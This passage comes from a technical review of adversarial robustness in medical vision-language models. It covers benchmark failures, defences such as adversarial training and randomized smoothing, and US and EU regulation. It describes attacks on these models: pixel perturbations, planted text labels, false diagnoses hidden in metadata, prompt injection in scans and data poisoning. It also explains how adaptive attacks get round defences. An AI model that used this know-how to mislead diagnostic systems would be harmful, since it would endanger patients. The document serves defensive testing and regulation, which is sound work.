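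MediConfusion only partly supports this explanation. Many models confuse the same pairs as BiomedCLIP, but so does RadFM, which doesn't use a CLIP-style encoder. When GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave different answers within a pair, they were mostly right, so they had kept some of the detail. MediConfusion suggests that the Gemini models may see the differences but lack the medical knowledge to interpret them. That fits Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was right in about half of such pairs, but not Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was right in 86%.

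A tester with access to a VLM's weights can examine its encoder separately by training a simple classifier on the encoder's output. If the classifier succeeds where the full model fails, the problem arises after the encoder. Lotfinia and colleagues trained their image-only classifier this way, using the frozen features of RAD-DINO, an encoder for radiographs. The classifier's balanced accuracy was higher than that of every VLM in the study, so the images contained usable information that the VLMs missed. Locating the fault in a particular VLM would require the same test on that model's own encoder.

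**Bias toward "yes".** On ProbMed's questions about conditions and positions, LLaVA-v1's results are almost exactly those of a model that always answers "yes". It got every question right for only 0.34% of images on conditions and 0.11% on positions, and always answering "yes" would score zero on this measure. The pattern doesn't extend to the type of scan and the organ, where LLaVA-v1 scored 25.27% and 40.53%. On chest X-rays, it answered 34.41% of the questions about conditions correctly. About 31% of these images are healthy and have a single question, to which the answer is "no". The rest have equal numbers of "yes" and "no" questions, so always answering "yes" would score half of 69%, or 34.4%.

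Some models lean toward "no" instead. Mistral Small 4 answered "yes" to only 8.4% of the questions about findings. Gemma 4, Qwen3-VL and MedGemma 1.5 said "no" whenever they answered such a question about the noise image or the cat. Open questions can produce the opposite tendency. When Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose medical images without supplying any, it reported disease more often than normal results. A tester should therefore measure the share of "yes" answers in the format that the clinic will use.

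**Negation.** Contrastive models have trouble with words like "no" and "without". *NAST* (Abbasi, Taghipour and Beheshti, 2026) uses pairs of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays from 6,965 studies. The questions in each pair differ only in how they describe an absent condition, such as "no cardiomegaly" (no enlarged heart) versus "normal heart size". All seven medical contrastive models did worse with the negated wording. *The Effect of Negation on CLIP in Medical Imaging* (Sheshappanavar, 2025) reports a similar weakness in CheXagent, which struggled to find the right X-rays when a prompt described the absence of pleural effusion (fluid around the lung).

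Abbasi and colleagues point out that most captions used in contrastive training describe what is present, but that can't be the whole explanation, since radiology reports contain many negated findings and at least one of the seven models was trained on them. Sheshappanavar attributes the problem to the similarity in meaning between a finding and its negation. The two also share most of their words, as in "pleural effusion" and "no pleural effusion", so a text encoder can easily place them close together.

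This weakness matters when someone uses a contrastive model as a classifier with prompts such as "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". Replacing the second prompt with "clear lungs" is a quick way to check for it. The weakness probably explains little of the ProbMed result. Yan and colleagues call their added questions "negation questions", but a question such as "Is there a collapsed lung?" contains no negation. The model has to reject a false finding rather than understand the word "no".

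### Whether strict scoring creates the result

One objection to scoring in pairs is that clinicians do not see scans in matched pairs, so giving no credit for one right answer creates a failure that patients would never experience. The objection is correct about the size of the fall, as GPT-4o's ProbMed score shows, and "worse than random" can indeed mislead. On MediConfusion, GPT-4o got 56% of single images right. Random guessing would get 50%, so it would make more errors than GPT-4o, even though it would get more pairs right. Reversing all of GPT-4o's answers would lower its pair accuracy to 6%.

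A clinician needs both answers to be right. Patel and Patel argue that confusing conditions that look alike is the mistake decision support should prevent. A model that reports a blocked artery in both patients, when only one has it, gives the doctor no information about either, although half of its answers are correct. Individual accuracy hides this failure whenever the answer the model gives most often is also the more common correct answer in the test.

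The task is still possible under strict scoring. In Lotfinia and colleagues' study, two radiologists scored 86% and 82% on a balanced set of 200 cases, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%. If errors were independent, a radiologist who scored 86% on single images would get both images right in about 74% of pairs. MediConfusion's main results don't compare the systems with radiologists.

The reply is stronger for models like LLaVA-Med, whose answers hardly depend on the image, than for GPT-4o. If a model's output shifts in the right direction with the image but favours one answer too much, the model may only need a different cut-off between "yes" and "no", which a developer can set using local scans. Changing the cut-off won't help a model that gives the same output for every image.

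## Choosing a defence and checking that it holds

A defence can change the model, check the file that reaches it, or limit what users can do with it. The right choice depends on the threat model, because a measure that stops an intruder in the archive may do nothing against a dishonest clinician. Somebody then has to test the defence by attacking it. Hussein, Shamshad and colleagues note in *PromptSmooth* that defences for medical models have repeatedly failed against newer and stronger attacks.

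### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training gives the model attacked images together with the correct answers. Its objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which developers approximate with a few steps of PGD. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. The objective covers only perturbations within the chosen budget, so it offers no protection against larger ones or against a false label typed onto the scan.

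*SafeMed-R1* (December 2025) applied this method to Qwen3-VL-4B, a general open model, using questions from OmniMedVQA, a benchmark that combines 73 public medical datasets. In the first stage of training, the model learned to imitate correct answers, with attacked inputs in half of the batches. One version then went through reinforcement learning. It wrote several answers to each question, a second model rated the reasoning, and training made the better-rated answers more likely. The attack in this stage searched for changes that lowered the rating. The rating doesn't depend on whether the final answer is correct, so this stage protects the quality of the reasoning more directly than it protects accuracy.

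The last column of the table is calculated from the two scores.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Net share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, untuned | 78.00% | 59.50% | 24% |
| MedGemma-4B, untuned | 68.75% | 54.38% | 21% |
| Qwen, clean training, direct answers | 95.43% | 26.07% | 73% |
| Qwen, clean training, reasoning | 94.25% | 25.14% | 73% |
| Qwen, adversarial training, direct answers | 92.77% | 82.27% | 11% |
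| Qwen, adversarial training, reasoning | 91.47% | 84.45% | 8% |

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by just under 3 points and increased training time by a third. The 59-point gain in the abstract is the difference between the two reasoning versions, and the gain over the untuned model is 25 points. After clean training, the reasoning version did slightly worse than the direct one, so reasoning gave no protection by itself, although the paper suggests that explicit reasoning makes a model more robust.

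The main gap in this evidence is that the paper doesn't give the test attack's budget or number of steps, so its strength is unclear. The training attack took five steps of 0.002 within a budget of 0.01. It changed the model's input embeddings instead of the image's pixels, so that budget has no fixed equivalent in grey levels.

The attack was probably weak, because the untuned Qwen model had no defence and kept about three-quarters of its correct answers. *Self-Calibrated Consistency can Fight Back for Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that BiomedCLIP's average accuracy fell almost to zero under an attack with a budget of one grey level. A model that keeps 84% of its answers under a weak attack may lose most of them under a strong one.

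The paper doesn't state the number of answer options either. With four options, guessing would score 25%, about what the cleanly trained models scored under attack. A successful PGD attack should push a model's accuracy well below chance, so a score near 25% would suggest that the attack disrupted how the models processed the image without reliably steering them to a wrong answer.

The untuned models also appear to have been tested on fewer questions. All their scores for the eight image types are whole percentages, which fits 100 questions per type, or 800 in total, while the stated test set has 17,662. With 800 questions, the margin of error is about 3 points, far too small to explain the gap between 59.50% and 26.07%. The fine-tuned models' scores don't quite fit the stated test set either. It has 848 questions on retinal OCT scans, so the reported 99.32% would mean 842.2 correct answers.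 The scores may be averages over several runs or come from a different sample.

The abstract also claims mathematically guaranteed robustness from a second method, randomized smoothing. But the results contain only PGD scores, and the limitations section says the guaranteed version takes too much computation to evaluate at a realistic scale.

### Why clean training may make a model more fragile

A model can learn patterns that predict the right answer in its training dataset but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) tested whether medical images contain such patterns. They trained a classifier and used PGD to alter its training images until the classifier gave a randomly chosen wrong label. They then trained a new classifier on the altered images with those wrong labels. To a person, each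 image still showed its original tissue or disease, so only the fragile patterns matched the new labels.

The new classifier nevertheless did well on unaltered test images with their correct labels. It scored 59% on nine types of tissue, where guessing would score 11%, and 82% on pneumonia, where guessing would score 50%. The fragile patterns therefore carry real information about the diagnosis, and ordinary training favours using them because they improve accuracy.

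This could explain the *SafeMed-R1* result. Clean training raised Qwen's accuracy by 17 points on questions from the same datasets, and part of that gain may have come from fragile patterns. But Mouton and colleagues studied small classifiers on 32 × 32 pixel images, so their experiment shows only that the explanation is plausible.

The attack may also have worked better on the fine-tuned models because they had learned to write answers in a fixed format, which gives PGD a precise target. An untuned model can phrase the same answer in many ways, and an attack that makes one wording less likely may not affect the others. A tester could check this by scoring both kinds of model on the probability of each answer option and attacking those probabilities directly.

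Clean training doesn't always have this effect. In *DGHFA*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a pathology model on clean images, and its accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 50.6% to 63.6%. Clean accuracy also rose, from 79.8% to 97.3%, so the model kept about the same share of its correct answers under attack (63% before fine-tuning and 65% after). A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own scans should repeat the pixel attacks afterwards, because the developer's results may no longer apply.

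### Making the image encoder more robust

For contrastive models, developers usually apply adversarial training to the image encoder. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with a chest X-ray model in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*. They trained it to resist attacks on broad categories as well as specific labels, because earlier methods had protected only the specific labels.

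They tested the adversarially trained model on three X-ray collections with a perturbation budget of 1/255. On CheXpert, the AUC was 0.876 on clean images and 0.724 under PGD. On the other two collections, it fell from 0.730 to 0.571 and from 0.639 to 0.562, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The medical results don't include the model without adversarial training, so a buyer can't see how much the defence lowered the AUC on clean images.

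In tests on ordinary photographs, a model trained against a budget of 1/255 had a robust accuracy of 44% at that budget but only 10% at 4/255. Training against 4/255 raised robust accuracy at 4/255 to 19% but lowered clean accuracy from 62% to 39%. A developer who advertises a robust model should therefore state the budget for both training and testing.

A robust encoder can also protect a generative model. The survey *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes FARE, a method that trains an encoder so that its features for an attacked image stay close to the original CLIP's features for the clean image. FARE needs no labels, and because the features change little, a developer can replace the old encoder with the new one. LLaVA-Med would be a good candidate because its CLIP encoder stayed frozen during training.

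Swapping the encoder is convenient but less effective than training the whole model. In Dong and colleagues' tests on BLIP, a general captioning model, the swap produced lower caption scores both on clean images (98.3 versus 101.0) and under attack (58.9 versus 62.5). *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) lists two further limits of its own encoder defence. Outsiders can't apply it directly to a closed model, and it doesn't protect the language component, so false statements in a question would still get through.

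**Distillation.** Hospitals may want a smaller, faster model. Xiao and colleagues trained a small image encoder to imitate a large medical one while also training it on attacked images. They report 86.3% accuracy on pathology images and 68.4% on chest X-rays under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255.

These figures need independent confirmation. A small model with no defence still scored 44.5% on the pathology images under the same attack, whereas Mouton and colleagues' undefended classifiers scored at most 0.04% under AutoAttack with half that budget. The datasets and image sizes differ, but larger images should, if anything, be easier to attack. One competing method in Xiao and colleagues' comparison also scored slightly higher under 20 steps of PGD than under a single-step attack, which suggests PGD was not working properly.

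*Self-Calibrated Consistency can Fight Back for Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models* presents a defence that works at the time of use, applying a "counterattack" to each image before classification without changing the model's weights. With this defence, BiomedCLIP averaged 34.0% under attack and 44.6% on clean images across several medical datasets. The attack used 10 steps of PGD and a budget of 1/255. A convincing test would use more steps and let the attacker take the counterattack into account.

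Han, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Light-weight Fine-tuning Method for Defending Adversarial Noise*, altered up to 30% of the image-caption pairs in a training set and then used fine-tuning to limit the damage. Their method may help a developer who doesn't trust the original training data, but repairing that damage doesn't by itself protect a finished model from an altered scan.

### Guarantees from randomized smoothing

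Randomized smoothing runs the model on many copies of an image, each with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel value, and returns the most common answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) describes the large random changes as drowning out the small deliberate change made by an attacker.

If a share p of the noisy copies gives the winning answer, and p is above one half, no change shorter than R can alter the outcome of the vote:

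$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. Software can run only a finite number of copies, so it uses a cautious lower estimate of p.

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.32. Changing every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by 4/255 produces a change of length about 6.1, which is 19 times R. A change of length 0.32 spread evenly over the image alters each value by only a fifth of a grey level. The guarantee is more useful against concentrated changes, since it would cover a change of four grey levels in about 140 pixels.

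More noise can't close this gap in practice. With 10,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, the largest radius anyone can certify is about 3.2σ, even if the model gives the same answer for every copy. A radius of 6.1 would need a σ of about 1.9, almost twice the full range from black to white, and no anatomy would remain visible. A smoothed model may still withstand a PGD attack at 4/255, but the certificate doesn't guarantee that it will.

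Words on a scan are even further outside the guarantee. White letters covering 500 black pixels amount to a change of length 39.

### Smoothing medical models

Smoothing works only if the model can classify noisy images, and medical contrastive models usually can't. Hussein and colleagues kept three such models unchanged and adjusted only the text prompts that describe each diagnosis. The few-shot version learns the prompts from noisy copies of 16 labelled images per class. The zero-shot version adjusts the prompts for each new image so that the model gives consistent, confident answers on noisy copies of that image. PromptSmooth combines the two versions.

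The table shows certified accuracy, the share of images that the model classifies correctly with a guarantee at the stated radius. The task was to recognise nine types of tissue on colon slides, so guessing would score about 11%.

| Method | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 49.4% | 20.8% | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Few-shot | 78.2% | 52.2% | 26.4% | 17.6% |
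| PromptSmooth | 81.8% | 74.8% | 48.4% | 45.6% |

The 11.0% for ordinary prompts shows a weakness of certified accuracy. At that noise level, the model's accuracy without any attack was also 11.0%, probably because it gave the same answer to every image. A constant answer is easy to certify but clinically useless. PromptSmooth has a similar problem on chest X-rays with three possible labels, where its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 33.4% and guessing would score 33.3%. Reports of certified accuracy should therefore include the chance baseline and the accuracy for each diagnosis.

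The guarantee may also not fully apply to PromptSmooth. It is proved for a single classifier that handles both the original and the altered image, but the zero-shot step adjusts the prompts to each image, so an altered image could produce different prompts and so a different classifier. The few-shot results avoid this because their prompts are fixed before testing. Counting only those results lowers certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 74.8% to 52.2%.

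Shamshad, Hussein and Nandakumar (2025) introduced PromptSmooth++, a successor to PromptSmooth, in *Parameter-Efficient Multimodal Adaptation for Certified Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*. They found that adjusting only the text worked poorly at high noise levels, so PromptSmooth++ also adapts the image side. They report significantly higher certified accuracy. One of the method's two versions still adapts to each test image, so the same doubt applies to that version.

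One difficulty with generative models is how long certification takes. Hussein and colleagues needed 1.9 seconds to certify an image on a contrastive model, but a generative model that takes one second per answer would need almost three hours for 10,000 copies. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, calculate that 100 to 1,000 times fewer copies can be enough, with little loss in the certified radius.

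The other difficulty is counting votes when answers differ in wording. Seferis and colleagues use a second language model to group answers with the same meaning. If this judge mislabels a share e of answers, equally often in both directions, and q is the winning answer's measured share of the vote, its true share is

$$p = \frac{q-e}{1-2e}$$

With q = 0.90 and e = 0.05, p is 0.94, so ignoring the judge's errors makes the certificate more conservative. But a medical judge may err in one direction. If it often counts "small pneumothorax" as a vote for "no significant abnormality", q will be too high and the guarantee will fail. Clinicians should check a sample of the judge's groupings before anyone relies on the radius.

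A certificate can also cover a model's features rather than its answer. *Provable Robustness in Multimodal Large Language Models via Feature Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) guarantees that an attacked image's features stay similar to the original ones. A small shift in features can still change a borderline diagnosis, so a buyer should ask what the guarantee covers.

### Checking files and limiting access

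Some attacks are easier to stop before the image reaches the model. Defences applied at that stage don't need access to the weights, so a hospital can use them with a closed model.

| Measure | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Digital signature added by the scanner | Later changes to the signed file | Changes made before signing or after the signature check |
| Repeating the conversion and comparing the result with the model's copy | Tampering in the conversion software | An original that somebody has already altered |
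| Comparison with the patient's earlier images | Many swapped scans | Perturbations, and patients with no earlier images |
| Text detection and removal of unneeded metadata | Many planted labels and instructions | Very faint text, and false statements in the question |
| Hiding answer probabilities | Attacks that estimate gradients from those scores | Attacks that use only the final answer, and transfer attacks |
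| Limits on queries | Long searches through the service | Transfer attacks, and people with several accounts |

To sign a file, the scanner computes a short digest of its contents and encrypts the digest with a private key. The hospital's software decrypts that digest with the matching public key and compares it with one it computes from the file itself. If even one pixel value has changed, the two digests differ. This check would detect that an intruder had added a tumour to a stored CT scan, which neither radiologists nor a more robust model can do reliably.

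The signature has to cover the patient's identity as well as the pixels, or an intruder could attach one patient's genuine, signed scan to another patient's record. Even then, the signature can't reveal a misleading camera angle or a printed pattern on the lens.

Many radiographs carry legitimate labels, so removing all detected text could delete the "L" or "R" that marks the patient's side. Software can mask words other than these markers in the model's copy and show the radiologist what it masked. Removing unneeded metadata is simpler and would have stopped the attack in which Güler and colleagues hid a false diagnosis in the metadata.

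Query limits are useful only when the service is the attacker's only route to the model. If an attack needs 10,000 queries and the provider allows 200 a day, the attack will take 50 days. But an attacker who wants to fool MedGemma can download it and run the same queries privately in much less time. Providers can also look for accounts that submit many nearly identical images, since this is rare in ordinary clinical use.

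### Attacking the defence

An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the defence. Without one, a tester may measure only how well the defence disrupts a standard attack program.

Suppose a developer rounds every pixel value in an image to one of 16 grey levels before passing the image to the model. A tiny change to a pixel usually makes no difference after rounding, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. PGD then has no direction to follow, and robust accuracy appears to equal clean accuracy. But an attacker can still find harmful changes by computing the gradient as if the rounding were absent, taking a step, and checking the result with the rounding in place.

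Other defences require different changes to the attack. If a defence adds random noise or crops the image at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. If a detector rejects suspicious images, the attacker adds the detector's score to the loss and searches for an image that passes the detector and misleads the model. For a model that reasons before answering, the attack has to work across several possible chains of reasoning. *SafeMed-R1* didn't include such an attack, so the 2-point advantage of its reasoning version may only mean that this version is harder to attack with PGD.

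Hidden gradients often produce the warning signs seen in Budathoki and Dhakal's segmentation study, such as a single-step attack beating one with many steps. Another warning sign is a transfer attack beating a white-box attack, because an attacker with less information should not do better.

A robustness result is more convincing when several different attacks give similar figures. Dong and colleagues report accuracy on ordinary photographs of 44.3% under PGD and 42.7% under AutoAttack, so the broader set of attacks found few additional failures. This agreement doesn't prove that no better attack exists. A hospital should ask for the defended model's code or full access to the model, and have someone other than the developer design the adaptive attack.

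### Whether a defence helps with ordinary errors

Signatures and query limits leave the model's answers to genuine images unchanged, so they can't improve its scores on paired questions or unusual anatomy. Adversarial training and smoothing could raise or lower those scores. The studies of these defences don't report either kind of test.

Both methods could harm performance on paired tests, because they favour answers that stay the same when the image changes slightly, while a paired test requires the answer to change when the finding does. Some MediConfusion pairs depend on small details, such as whether an artery is narrowed or completely blocked. Noise with σ = 0.25 has a standard deviation of 64 grey levels and could easily hide such details.

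In Mouton and colleagues' study, a classifier with adversarial training relied more on the kidney itself when identifying a kidney on CT. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images by 2 to 12 points but improved it on degraded versions of four of the five datasets. On degraded retinal OCT scans, accuracy rose from 28% to 61%. Imam and colleagues found that a light form of fine-tuning on a few examples made medical models more robust to ordinary image corruption.

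Better use of the visible anatomy might improve a model's score on the benchmark by Mayer and colleagues. It may not overcome a strong bias toward typical anatomy, because training on attacked images of typical patients still teaches the model that people have two separate kidneys. Training on more images of unusual anatomy, or on paired questions with opposite answers, would address that bias more directly.

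A tester should therefore run the clean, paired and unusual-anatomy tests before and after adding a defence, using the same images and questions. In an invented example, a defence raises robust accuracy from 5% to 60% but lowers pair accuracy on clean images from 40% to 28%. The same-answer rate rises from 45% to 65%, so the model responds less to real differences between patients. A clinic with little exposure to pixel attacks would be better off without that defence.

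## Meeting regulators' requirements on security and robustness

Regulators in the United States and the European Union expect developers of medical AI to consider adversarial inputs. None of the main regulatory texts specifies an attack, a perturbation budget or a minimum robust accuracy, so developers have to choose their own tests and justify them. The US cybersecurity rules already apply, and the EU's rules on adversarial examples will start applying to most medical devices in August 2028.

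### Which products the FDA regulates

Some decision support software for clinicians doesn't count as a medical device under US law, but this exclusion doesn't cover software intended to analyse medical images. A company that sells a VLM for reading chest X-rays therefore can't avoid regulation by telling doctors to check the answers.

General chatbots are different because their developers don't sell them for diagnosis. MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots currently fall outside the FDA's remit. Güler and colleagues misled three general models with a one-word label on photographs of moles. No medical regulator had checked for this weakness, although patients already use these products.

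The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component. In September 2026 a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that none of them used generative AI. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy Innolitics, describes an apparent exception. UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, follows up with patients between visits and is not an imaging product. It uses a language model to talk to patients but follows a fixed protocol underneath, so the FDA may not count it as generative.

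Several generative imaging products have only the FDA's breakthrough designation. They include report-drafting tools from Aidoc, Harrison.ai and a subsidiary of Radiology Partners, and a Modella AI tool that analyses pathology images together with clinical data. DeepHealth's cleared product doesn't write reports. There appears to be no public FDA summary yet for a generative imaging device, and so no official record of how one performed under attack.

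### Current cybersecurity rules in the United States

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied to new submissions since March 2023. It covers "cyber devices", meaning devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA counts devices that could connect by accident. Developers must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after release, maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and list every software component.

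The FDA's current guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), explains how to meet these duties. Its recommendations are not binding, so a developer may use another approach that satisfies the law.

The FDA recommends that developers assume an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter, drop or replay its traffic. Mirsky and colleagues gained this kind of access in a real hospital. A developer who follows the guidance can't exclude altered scans from the threat model by assuming that hospital networks are safe.

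Developers also cannot dismiss attacks on imaging models on the grounds that nobody has recorded one. The FDA considers it impossible to estimate the likelihood of a security incident from historical data, so it asks developers to assess how easily someone could exploit a weakness. It also asks how the device would withstand an attack that could harm many patients at once. One example would be tampering with the software that converts scans for the model, because every image passes through it.

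The FDA recommends testing a product with malformed and unexpected inputs, and also penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into the product. The penetration test report should state the testers' independence and expertise, and the test's scope, duration, methods and findings. Developers should repeat security tests at regular intervals after release, for example every year.

A penetration test can satisfy this description without touching the model if the testers attack only the login page, the network connection and the update system. A developer who wants evidence about adversarial images has to include the model in the test's scope and name the attacks, such as PGD on the converted image. A buyer reading the report should check the scope first.

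### The FDA's draft guidance on AI

The FDA addressed attacks on models more directly in a January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The draft describes model evasion, in which attackers craft or modify inputs to cause wrong classifications, and data poisoning, in which they insert false or altered data. The FDA listed the final version as a lower-priority guidance for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, and doesn't appear to have published it.

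The draft has probably influenced reviews anyway. In *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, the law firm Hogan Lovells reports a dramatic increase in the FDA's security questions about AI devices. It dates the increase to the draft and to the FDA's recognition of AAMI CR515:2025, an industry report on the security of machine learning devices. Some questions concern products with a USB port but no internet connection.

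The draft's minimum tests are penetration testing and fuzz testing, which feeds malformed inputs to software to see whether it fails. Fuzz testing is a poor way to find adversarial images, because a perturbed scan is a valid file. A model could pass thousands of fuzz tests and still fail under a PGD attack that changes each pixel by at most one grey level.

The FDA suggests defending against evasion with adversarial training and strict checks that inputs fit expected patterns. Such checks would stop a photograph of a cat from reaching a chest X-ray model, but probably not an X-ray with changes of four grey levels. The FDA also asks developers to explain how they handle any loss of ordinary performance from adversarial training. This is useful because that loss differs widely between studies.

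The draft covers blurred scans and unfamiliar scanners in a separate section on performance validation. Where the risk justifies it, developers should test how the model performs when its inputs change in reasonably foreseeable ways. They should also break down results by patient group, hospital and equipment, and the FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. The section doesn't mention paired questions, so a developer could follow it without measuring the same-answer rate.

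The public may learn little about these security tests. The draft recommends that public summaries describe the type of model, its limitations, its training and test data, its statistical confidence and how the developer will update it. The list doesn't mention attacks, so a hospital that wants to know a model's robust accuracy or attack success rate will have to ask the developer.

Updates can also leave a model's robustness untested. Developers can agree a predetermined change control plan with the FDA, which lets them make specified changes without a new application as long as the device remains safe and effective. The FDA published final guidance on these plans for AI devices in August 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Fine-tuning on clean images can make a model much easier to attack, so any plan that permits retraining should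 also require the developer to repeat the pixel attacks afterwards.

### Proposals for generative devices

In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on its discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and the comment period closed on 19 October. The agency states that the paper is not draft guidance and doesn't set out what the FDA expects in submissions.

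Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) explains that the FDA's paper bases risk on how strongly the software directs or takes action and on the consequences of a wrong output. A tool that tells a doctor to start treatment for a stroke would therefore need stronger evidence than one that describes a mild skin rash.

Developers would test the product across up to ten areas, two of which closely match tests of VLMs. Innolitics lists prompt injection and other adversarial prompts under "scope maintenance", where refusing too many legitimate requests also counts as a failure. Under "robustness", developers would repeat the same input, reword it and change the order of its parts. MedGemma would do badly when the order changes, judging by Khoramfar and colleagues' results. Innolitics' summary doesn't mention altered pixels.

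The FDA would evaluate the finished product, not the underlying model alone. This is sensible because Paul and colleagues found that the software around a model can make it more vulnerable. The agency is also considering shared benchmarks, which would make products easier to compare. But a model's training data may already include a public benchmark's questions, as the paper acknowledges.

A more doubtful idea is to accept greater uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics supports this trade because monitoring can catch failures that no earlier study would have predicted. The argument is good for common failures but weak for targeted attacks. If clinicians review a random 1% of outputs, they have about a 5% chance of seeing at least one of five scans altered by an attacker, but over a 99% chance of seeing at least one of 500 scans with errors caused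 by a software update.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which would include motion blur. A separate paragraph on security requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, including data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, and adversarial examples.

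The security paragraph begins with attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit a system's vulnerabilities. A developer might argue that this excludes a dermatologist who alters a photograph before submitting it, because the dermatologist is an authorised user. But the list of attacks is not limited to unauthorised parties, so a cautious developer would test for dishonest users as well as intruders. The wording also allows a developer to rely partly on detection, such as by checking digital signatures, instead of making the model more robust.

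An AI medical device is high-risk under the Act if an independent assessor, called a notified body, has to check it before sale. This covers most diagnostic VLMs, because the EU's Medical Device Regulation generally requires such a check for software that informs diagnosis.

The 2026 amendment to the Act set two dates for high-risk duties. The duties for medical devices moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*. Stand-alone systems in fields listed in Annex III, such as employment and education, must comply from 2 December 2027. Some medical devices may also fall under Annex III, according to IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”*. The annex includes systems for triaging emergency patients, so their developers should check whether the earlier date applies.

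The Act also has a grace period for systems already on the market. The amendment clarified the scope of this period, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. These systems are generally exempt from the high-risk duties until their developers make significant design changes. A hospital could therefore buy a device in 2029 that nobody has assessed against Article 15.

According to MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the industry body wanted the AI requirements to apply only through the medical device rules, so that developers would not have to comply with two sets of rules, but lawmakers rejected this. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies, replies that developers have to meet the same requirements either way, and that one assessment can cover both laws. It is more worried about capacity, because notified bodies may need a new designation under the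 AI Act and legislators have left almost two years largely unused.

Until August 2028, developers must follow the Medical Device Regulation. It requires them to build software according to the state of the art, including in information security, and to specify protection against unauthorised access. It doesn't mention adversarial examples. A notified body could reasonably ask for attack tests under the "state of the art" requirement, but the regulation doesn't explicitly require developers to run them.

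Once the AI Act's duties apply, European buyers should receive more information than the FDA's draft would make public. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which the developer tested the system. But the Act doesn't define how to measure robustness. If a model's accuracy falls from 80% on clean images to 68% under attack, the developer could report a robust accuracy of 68% or say that the model keeps 85% of its accuracy. Both figures are hard to interpret without knowing the attack and its budget.

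### Matching attacks to the rules

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a taxonomy in 2025 that sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and by the stage at which the attack occurs. It is voluntary and sets no pass mark, but it gives developers standard names to use in a threat model. The table compares its terms with those in the FDA's 2025 draft and Article 15.

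| What the tester tries | NIST | FDA draft | Article 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perturbation of a scan | Evasion | Model evasion | Adversarial examples or model evasion |
| A backdoor planted by a partner hospital | Backdoor poisoning | Data poisoning, backdoors | Data poisoning |
| An instruction hidden in a scan by an outsider | Indirect prompt injection | No separate entry | No separate entry, but arguably an adversarial example |
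| A blurred or noisy scan | Not an attack | Foreseeable changes in input | Errors, faults and inconsistencies |
| Paired questions on clean images | Not an attack | General performance validation | General duty on accuracy |

The last row matters for models that score below chance on paired questions. Such a score belongs with the evidence on accuracy. A developer who mistook it for a security problem might respond with adversarial training.

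The UK government's voluntary code of practice on AI cybersecurity, published in January 2025, covers data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. Under the code, developers should test models for security before release, but they choose which attacks to use and decide what result is acceptable.

### Whether the rules should set a pass mark

There are good reasons not to write a fixed test into law. If the rules required robustness to perturbations of 1/255, developers could train for only that size and leave the model exposed to larger changes, as happened in Dong and colleagues' tests on photographs. A fixed attack would also soon become outdated, because even a small refinement, such as the new starting point in *Beyond Random Starts*, can make an attack much stronger. The right test also depends on the product, since a perturbation matters more for a tool that approves insurance claims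 than for one that only the treating radiologist uses.

But giving developers complete freedom over how they test rewards weak testing. A developer who runs five steps of PGD can report a higher robust accuracy than a competitor who runs 100 steps with several restarts, and both can call their model robust. Neither Article 15 nor the FDA's draft explicitly requires developers to state even the attack's budget, which *SafeMed-R1* left out.

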